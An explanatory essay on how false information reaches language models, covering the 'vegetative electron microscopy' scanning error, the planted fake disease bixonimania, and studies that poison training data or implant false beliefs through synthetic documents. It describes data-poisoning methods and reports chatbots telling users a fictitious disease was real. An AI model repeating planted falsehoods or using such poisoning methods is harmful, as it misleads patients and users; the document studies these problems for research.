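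A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater and wrote about it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in more papers, most of them with authors in Iran. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

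Publishers responded to the term differently. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 for several reasons, including compromised peer review and "nonstandard phrases". Elsevier at first defended the term's use in a paper it had published, saying the term was short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures. That explanation didn't fit well, because the paper was about cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. Elsevier later issued a correction.

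### A test with passages from the old papers

Companies seldom publish their training data, so Snoswell and colleagues tested the models by giving each one text from the original papers and checking whether it continued with the false term or with something more sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the false term, but two earlier models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not.

For a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained "vegetative electron microscopy". Together they were apparently 2.2 times as likely as the next option. This ratio doesn't give the probability of the false term, because it would be the same for probabilities of 66 and 30 per cent as for 22 and 10 per cent. Snoswell and colleagues also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but give no figures for these models.

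They then compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the term most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of copied web pages. This is a reasonable guess, because GPT-3's training data included a filtered version of Common Crawl and GPT-2's and BERT's did not. But GPT-3 was also trained on two collections of books whose contents OpenAI has not published, and a badly scanned journal could have been in either.

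GPT-3 was also much bigger, with 175 billion weights to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and bigger models memorise more. GPT-2 could therefore have trained on the scanned text without memorising any of it, much as Pythia 12B memorised almost none of *Harry Potter*. BERT is harder still to compare, because it was trained to fill in missing words in a text rather than continue it.

Even an exact completion doesn't quite prove that the text was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to nine billion weights could reproduce a target passage word for word after a few steps of further training on specially prepared texts. Those texts shared no run of words of a set length or longer with the passage. Without this further training, the models rarely completed text exactly if it was missing from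 the corpus. For "vegetative electron microscopy", a garbled scan or a paper that used the term is still by far the most likely source.

### Completing a passage and making a claim

A model that has memorised the faulty scan will continue it with the false term, just as Llama 3.1 70B continues *Harry Potter* with the right words. The false term is the correct prediction here because it comes next in the scan. Completing the scan this way doesn't show that the model would name vegetative electron microscopy as a technique in a report of its own.

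Other prompts could test that.

| Prompt | What the false term in the answer would show |
|---|---|
| The words just before the term in the scanned page | The model remembers the scan |
| A new methods section that stops after "We examined the samples by" | The model uses the term in new text |
| "What is vegetative electron microscopy used for?" | The model treats the term as real, or goes along with the question |

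The last prompt needs a control, because a model may explain almost any technical-sounding name. Researchers could also ask about a phrase that is not in any paper, such as "dormant electron microscopy". If the model explained both phrases equally readily, its answer about "vegetative electron microscopy" would not be evidence that it had copied an error.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the 2025 results don't show what a current chatbot would do. A current chatbot's training data probably include both the old scan and the articles that call "vegetative electron microscopy" nonsense. It might still complete the 1959 passage with the false term but explain, if asked, that no such technique exists.

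### Did models put the term into papers?

Snoswell and colleagues note that the term became more common in the 2020s, and they looked for the cause in language models. Magazinov had suggested a similar explanation to Retraction Watch, that an AI model may have picked up the phrase from the scan and produced it in text that a network of fraudsters in Iran then plagiarised.

Only some of the papers are recent enough for this to be possible. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, too late for the papers of 2017 and 2019. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after the wastewater paper, but that paper could have been written with an earlier program based on GPT-3.

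Translation and copying might account for most of the rest. The wastewater paper matched a Farsi advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered places on the paper's author list. This suggests the paper came from a paper mill, a business that produces research papers and sells authorship. Paper mills reuse text, so one mistranslation could easily spread to several papers without the use of a chatbot.

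The small number of papers also suggests that chatbots did not play a large role. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard method in materials science, and researchers worldwide use chatbots to polish their English. If the models often replaced "scanning" with "vegetative", the phrase should appear in far more than 22 papers, and those papers should not come mostly from one country. Editors may have caught some cases, and a chatbot may have written the phrase in a few of the later papers, but the test showed only that models had learned the term.

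### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She and her team invented a condition that turns the eyelids pink or dark after too much blue light from screens. They wrote about it in two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

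The preprints contained many clues that bixonimania was invented. The lead author was listed as Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that translates roughly as "lying loser", from a made-up university in a made-up city. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab, and the preprints credited some of the funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*. One preprint stated, "This entire paper is made up". The term "bixonimania" was itself a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. Osmanovic Thunström says that the team consulted physicians and patients about how to avoid doing harm.

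Several chatbots repeated the term "bixonimania" in April 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats their answers from a news report in *Nature* by Chris Stokel-Walker. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

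A person with sore eyes who asked a chatbot one short question would probably not have seen the name bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots began with conjunctivitis and allergies. She had to add that she wasn't in pain, spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. Even then, the chatbot went through several other conditions before it got to bixonimania.

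### Search or training?

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training. She says that language models are built largely on Common Crawl, and she placed the term in several kinds of source so that it would look credible once a crawler collected it. She also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time. Given the dates, the first answers are much more likely to have come from real-time access than from training.

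| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| Later in April 2024 | Perplexity says it affects one person in 90,000 |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
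| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |

The date of Copilot's answer comes from *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. *AI is a TOOL, NOT the Truth*, from the newsletter Decisive Liberty, gives the same date for Copilot and Gemini and places Perplexity's answer later that month. Both articles probably relied on *Nature*, so the newsletter adds little independent support.

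If the date is right, neither Copilot nor Gemini can have used the preprints, because only the blog posts were online. The models are also very unlikely to have been trained on those posts, the first of which was only four weeks old. A crawler has to copy a page, and a company has to include the copy in a corpus, train a model on it and release the model, which normally takes many months. A search engine, however, can find a new page within days. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Perplexity also answers questions by searching the web.

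The first two chatbots gave their answers before anything that looked like a medical paper existed, so a blog post was apparently enough. This complicates a popular explanation of the experiment. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, quoted in To Vima, may well be right that models are generally more likely to pass on false information when it looks like a medical paper than when it looks like a social media post, but the first two answers don't fit that explanation.

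A third possibility is that the model had no source at all for some of the answers. Smithsonian magazine reports that some questions named bixonimania and others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Copilot's phrase "intriguing and relatively rare" is generic enough to fit almost any disease that a user had heard of but the model had no information about. If the question contained the name, a model could have written this without finding any page about the disease. As a control, the team could have asked the same question about a second invented disease that they had not posted anywhere.

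The answers to questions about symptoms are better evidence, because nobody could guess the word "bixonimania" from a description of pink eyelids. A chatbot that supplied the name must have got it from a page, either by searching or through training. Perplexity may have copied its figure of one in 90,000 from one of the team's posts, or it may have found the disease through search and made up the figure.

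It is harder to tell whether later answers came from training data or from a search. According to Scientific American, chatbots were still suggesting the condition in 2025, and by then a new model could have had the blog posts and preprints in its training data. But judging by the experiments of Wei and colleagues with repeated passages, a handful of pages would probably have only a weak effect on the model's weights. A chatbot that searched could use even a few pages.

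Testing models with search turned off would mostly settle whether they learned the name "bixonimania" in training or found it through search. Researchers could put the same questions to two versions of a company's model, one with training data that end before March 2024 and one with later data. If only the later version produced the name, that version had learned it in training. If neither version produced it until search was turned on, the name came from the retrieved pages. The published accounts don't include such a test.

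Osmanovic Thunström's warning holds even if search explains most of the answers, because a false diagnosis misleads a patient whether the chatbot found it online or learned it in training. But the experiment provides less evidence about training than she suggests. The test of "vegetative electron microscopy" provides stronger evidence, because GPT-3 on its own could not look anything up.

### A sentence in a medical journal

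In November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a hospital in northern India. The study looked at possible causes of the condition, including screen time. Patients with mild POM averaged about 3.1 hours, those with moderate POM 5.3 and those with severe POM 6.6.

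In their discussion of screens, they claim that bixonimania is "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cite the second preprint, under the name of Izgubljenovic. None of the 250 patients had a diagnosis of bixonimania, and the results don't depend on it. The claim is background and closely fits the finding about screen time, which may be why nobody questioned it.

Probably no one involved had read much of the preprint, but this doesn't mean that a chatbot supplied the reference. A web search for blue light and dark circles could have turned up the preprint, whose title contains "blue light" and "periorbital hyperpigmentation". The title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". RCT stands for randomised controlled trial, and a hurried reader might take "r-BS" for another technical abbreviation.

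The journal retracted the article 16 months later. The notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*) mentions three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and says the editors no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. It adds that the authors disagreed with the decision.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible for chatbots that search, since they may well give more weight to a journal than to a blog, but she doesn't compare answers from before and after the article. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* says, citing *Nature*, that Perplexity was still describing bixonimania as an emerging disease in 2026. This is a small hint that she is right, because Banchhor and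 colleagues also used the word "emerging", but it is an ordinary way to describe any new disease.

Translators and paper mills probably account for most uses of "vegetative electron microscopy" in journals, while bixonimania entered the literature through a clinical study that described it as a newly emerging form of a real condition. No one has shown that a chatbot wrote the sentence in either case, though it is possible. Either way, the papers are now available to later models.

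### Removing the errors

Chatbots' answers about bixonimania changed quickly once the hoax became widely known. In April 2026, a Straight Arrow News reporter asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. When the reporter asked whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three replied that it was not a real disease.

The first result is weak evidence of a change, because Osmanovic Thunström got the name only after a long exchange. The second is more informative, but it doesn't show that the companies corrected their models' weights. *Nature* had just published its report, so a chatbot that searched for the name would have found pages calling it a hoax. Straight Arrow News doesn't say whether the chatbots searched. Without search, the same models might have answered differently or not at all.

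An error in a model's weights is harder to remove, because retracting a paper has no effect on a model that has already trained on it. A company could leave every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" out of the next model's training data, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles explaining that the term is nonsense. It would also work only for errors that somebody has already found. Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes, and few researchers outside the large companies have the computers to search it for other errors.

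Retraction notices may not help much either. The *Cureus* notice doesn't contain the word "bixonimania" or identify the sentence that was wrong. The original article is still online with that sentence in it. A corpus could easily include the article without the notice, and even a model trained on both would have to connect them through the title of the study to learn which disease was fictitious.

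Correcting the pages that chatbots retrieve is faster, but new pages can introduce errors just as fast. The newsletter Decisive Liberty opens its article about the hoax by claiming that ChatGPT diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. Further down, it gives 40 million as the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health every day. It also says that *Cureus* retracted its paper only after the hoax became public, although the retraction notice is dated eight days before the report in *Nature*. A chatbot that searches for bixonimania today could find this article among the corrections and repeat the false claim about 40 million diagnoses while correctly telling a user that the disease is fake.

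## When a model can and cannot tell that its training data are wrong

GPT-3 completed an old bacteriology passage with "vegetative electron microscopy" because those words came next in the text it had learned. A microbiologist would have noticed that the phrase was wrong. The argument that a model often can't notice such errors has three premises.

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the text of its corpus, whether or not the text is true.
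2. An error in the style of a fact is as easy to predict as a fact.
3. If nothing else in the corpus bears on the error, nothing marks it as wrong.

If all three hold, a model will treat the error just as it treats a true statement learned from a single reliable page.

The first premise holds for pretraining. Post-training can reward true answers, but only when a rater recognizes them or they match a reference answer. The other two premises hold for only some errors.

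### Seven documents against three

Suppose ten pages in a corpus say when *The Holm Ferry* came out. Seven say 1921 and three say 1912, perhaps because somebody once swapped two digits. If a model gives 1921 a probability of *q* and 1912 the rest, its average loss on the year is

loss = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

| Probability given to 1921 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
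| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives 1921 a probability of exactly 70 per cent. A base model that had learned these pages well, and had no other evidence, would therefore give 1921 a probability of about 70 per cent. The calculation does not depend on which year is right. If the seven pages had all copied one mistake, the model would give that mistake the same probability.

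If only one page in the corpus gives a date, the loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is now the probability the model assigns to that date, and it is lowest when *q* is 100 per cent. A model that had learned the page thoroughly would be almost certain of the date even if the date was wrong. In practice, a single copy often leaves only a weak trace in the weights, so the model might be unsure, but not because it had detected an error.

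This kind of confidence measures how consistently the training data support a claim. Consistency is often a fair guide to the truth because most pages about well-known facts are right, which probably helps explain why GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It is a poor guide when many pages share a mistake or only one page covers the claim.

Asking the model the same question twice and having it decline if the answers differ, as in the *Nature* tests, helps only when the training pages disagree. If the pages split seven to three, two answers at a temperature of 1 would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the model would decline 42 per cent of the time. But if the model had learned a date from a single wrong page, it would give the same wrong date twice and pass the check.

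### Common misconceptions

If training rewards imitation, a model that is better at imitating people should repeat more of their mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When they asked GPT-3 whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it answered that coughing can help. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with access to the internet.

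The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size.

Two features of the test could have exaggerated this trend. "No comment" counted as a truthful answer, which favours small models that say very little. Lin and colleagues also dropped some draft questions because the largest GPT-3 model consistently got them right, which made the final set harder for that model. But larger models still did worse when they had to choose between prepared answers, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend even though the questions weren't chosen to be hard for it. Larger models did better on similarly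 worded questions that didn't involve a popular misconception. Imitation is therefore a good explanation for much of the result.

The test is now mostly of historical interest, because its main results come from models with little or none of the post-training that current assistants receive. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It probably works better on these than on other errors, because many web articles correct them and raters are likely to recognise them. Few articles correct a wrong publication date for an obscure novel, and raters are unlikely to notice the error.

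Even rare errors in training data can affect a model. In an experiment by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, a small amount of false medical text in the training data increased the harmful content in models' answers. The affected models could still do well on common benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review that describes this kind of result, concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe. A model can answer a benchmark's questions correctly and still have learned something dangerous about a drug or disease that the benchmark doesn't cover.

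### Errors with a pattern and errors without one

Some errors are harder to predict than the truth. If a thousand people add up the same bill, the correct totals will all match, but the wrong ones may differ from one another.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this matters by training models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a false rule that was the same for every problem of a given type. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

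share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ)]

The sum includes every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for that problem. A model that only matched the frequencies in its corpus would score 50 per cent.

| Model size | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

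The two larger models had a different design and corpus, and Krestnikov tested them on problems they had not trained on, so the rows don't show the effect of size alone. But in each row, the model favored the truth somewhat over random errors and not at all over a consistent false rule. Models below 86 million weights showed no preference for the truth in the first of these experiments, even over random errors.

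The more often a consistent error appeared, the more the model favoured it. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 90 per cent of comparisons when 80 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule. Random errors influenced the model much less, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. When there were four different wrong solutions for each correct one, the model still gave the correct one 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent expected if it had matched the frequencies.

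Some of a model's apparent preference for the truth arises because the correct answer is more common in the training data than any single wrong one. Suppose three pages give the correct year, 1921, for *The Holm Ferry* and seven others give seven different wrong years. A model that matched these frequencies would put 30 per cent on 1921 and 10 per cent on each of the others. At a low temperature it would usually answer 1921, even with no preference for the truth. Krestnikov's measure removes this effect by adding up all the wrong answers. An older measure, which compares the correct solution with only one wrong one, made the advantage look three to four times as large.

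It is less clear why random errors lose the remaining ground. Krestnikov argued in the first version of the paper that a model prefers the set of answers it can describe most compactly. Two further experiments failed to support the claim that this preference grows with the length of the description, and Krestnikov withdrew that claim. In a separate experiment, one consistent false rule also lost ground to the truth, which held 55.6 per cent, so consistency doesn't always protect an error.

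The advantage may well be smaller for facts about novels. A model can learn the rules behind correct solutions from other mathematical problems, but no rule gives a novel's publication date. Krestnikov also replaced names throughout passages from Wikipedia, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

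### Contradictions within Wikipedia

The third premise applies only to errors that nothing else in the corpus contradicts. Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data, gives some idea of how common contradictions are. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) used software to check 700 random statements from the English edition against the rest of the encyclopedia. The software flagged 44 statements as contradicted, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3 per cent of the 700. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 1.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the true rate could be higher because the software may have missed some contradictions.

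For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly dates the creation of the title to 1492.

In a larger collection of contradictions, 55 per cent were numerical, and in 42 per cent of those the numbers differed by only one. Many involved dates. A publication year that is off by one is easy to miss because it rarely conflicts with anything except another statement of when the work was published.

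A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which page, and it isn't easy to find. Semnani and colleagues' best automatic system scored 75.1 per cent on AUROC, the chance that the system rates a contradicted statement as more suspicious than an uncontradicted one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The system could search the whole encyclopedia and compare passages side by side, which ordinary training does not do.

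The 3.3 per cent also leaves out the errors that matter most for the third premise. If one article gives the wrong year for a little-known novel and no other article mentions the year, a search for contradictions will not find the error.

### When related facts expose an error

A model might still catch a wrong publication date by using other kinds of facts, such as the plot. In *The Holm Ferry*, Karin inherits her father's ferry in 1919, so the novel is very unlikely to have come out in 1912. A model that had learned the plot from reviews would have evidence against 1912, even if the only page with a publication date gave that year. But it would have to connect the two facts, and the question "When did *The Holm Ferry* come out?" contains nothing about the plot.

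In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how well related knowledge protects a model from false training data. They chose 24 false statements of four kinds and, for each, wrote a detailed account of a world in which the statement was true. A language model turned each account into tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B separately for each statement, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

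| Kind of false statement | Example |
|---|---|
| About events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| About earlier events, but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Technical and plausible at first sight | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obviously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

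The models came to use most of the plausible false statements as they would ordinary knowledge. After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), a model used the false temperature in recipes and in code for a smart oven. Telling the models that they had just learned something false, and should answer from common sense, reduced their use of the false statements only slightly. Counterarguments from another model usually failed to change their answers.

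Prompting Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, to think longer and more critically made almost no difference either, even with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. One answer included the common advice of 350°F but still gave 450°F as the temperature.

Models learned the obviously false statements less firmly. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. The false law conflicts with much of what the model has learned, because so many other documents discuss gravity.

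Slocum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a smaller model's internal activations, and tested it on subjects it had not seen. It identified most of the false statements, but labeled as true all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The statements about later events match the third premise most closely, because nothing in the original corpus contradicted them.

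Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked more directly for signs of doubt in Qwen3-8B. They translated the numbers in the model's middle layers into the words those numbers make more likely, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model processed a false statement. After a model was trained on 10,000 documents about one false statement, they were rare for that statement but still common for other false ones.

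Training had therefore removed the sign of doubt about the one statement, but not everywhere. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that rejects a false statement won't write text that assumes it, so the researchers had to use another model's text in those cases. The training also made these models worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones.

Neither study shows how much a single error on a careless web page would affect a model, because such a page is very different from tens of thousands of documents that all support one story. The studies suggest that related facts protect a model best against errors that contradict a lot of common knowledge. The wrong date for *The Holm Ferry* contradicts only one detail of a plot that hardly anyone has written about.

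### Learning which sources to rely on

People can discount a claim because of where it appears. A model has less information for making that judgment, because ordinary training treats text from every source as equivalent, as *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out. *The SMeL Test* (2025) adds that models have to tell the sources of unlabeled documents apart mainly by superficial features of style.

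A text's style affects what models learn from it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on texts that contradicted each other and found that the models favoured claims in formal texts with few spelling mistakes. The preference was clearer in larger models. It seems to come from agreement between texts. The models favoured features that marked a text as consistent with most of the other data, and changing how consistent the texts with a given feature were could create or erase a preference for it.

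A preference for formal text would help a model reject a wrong date in a badly spelled forum post. It wouldn't help the model reject a false term in a scientific journal, and might strengthen the error, because journals are formal and usually agree with one another.

A model can also learn how much to trust a particular source from its record. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people made-up aliases and wrote short definitions linking each alias to a person. Every definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. The training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases, which always agreed with the first source's definitions and never with the second's.

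The researchers then trained the model, Pythia 2.8B, on definitions of new aliases from both sources, this time without any questions and answers to show which definitions were right. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if the definition had come from the first source, so it had learned more from the source with the better record.

The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. It also depended on word order in the definitions, and disappeared for most orders in which the person's name didn't come last. The researchers could not explain why, in one test, the model learned definitions from a completely new source better than those from the reliable one.

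They also varied the reliability of the two sources. When both were right half the time, the model didn't distinguish between them. When the first was right 95 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent, the model learned the first source's false definitions better than the second source's true ones. If the same happens in ordinary training, a model that has learned to rely on Wikipedia will be especially likely to learn Wikipedia's mistakes.

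*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with named sources. Two news sites described the same chatbots differently, and other training texts matched one site's descriptions more often than the other's. The models learned to give the more reliable site's answer in every condition tested.

Both experiments used small artificial datasets in which other texts repeatedly confirmed or contradicted each source. On the real web, a model can learn how reliable a source is only if it can recognise the source and has enough independent text to check it against. The only review of *The Holm Ferry* might be on a blog that covers nothing but forgotten Danish novels. If nobody else writes about those novels, the model has no way to learn whether the blog is accurate.

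Developers could make sources easier to recognise by labelling documents during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes this method for models with up to eight billion weights. The last tenth of training omits the labels so that the finished model also works without them. Models trained this way learned more efficiently, but this doesn't show that they would reject a false statement from an unreliable site.

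### Looking the answer up

Search can correct an error without any change to the weights. If a library catalogue gives 1921 for *The Holm Ferry*, a chatbot that finds the entry can answer correctly even if it learned 1912 in training. But a chatbot that decides when to run a search may not run one if its weights already give 1912 a probability close to 100 per cent.

It also has to find the right page, rather than one like the posts about bixonimania. Even in a good source, pages can contradict each other. Semnani and colleagues checked AmbigQA, a set of questions each meant to have one clear answer in Wikipedia, and found that 4.0 per cent of the answers contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking software, 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported were also contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. A program that stopped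 at the first relevant article could call such a claim true or false, depending on which article it found.

One remedy is to retrieve several pages and have the model compare them. *ConflictScore* (2026) pairs TruthfulQA questions with web documents and prompts the model to look for contradictions and choose the most reliable answer. Another prompt points out a conflict in the model's first response and asks the model to reconsider which sources are most authoritative. Retrieval gives the model a comparison that training never made explicit, but the model still has to judge which sources are reliable.

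Comparison also needs at least two pages that disagree. If a search for *The Holm Ferry* finds only the page from which the model learned the wrong date, the search will confirm the error.
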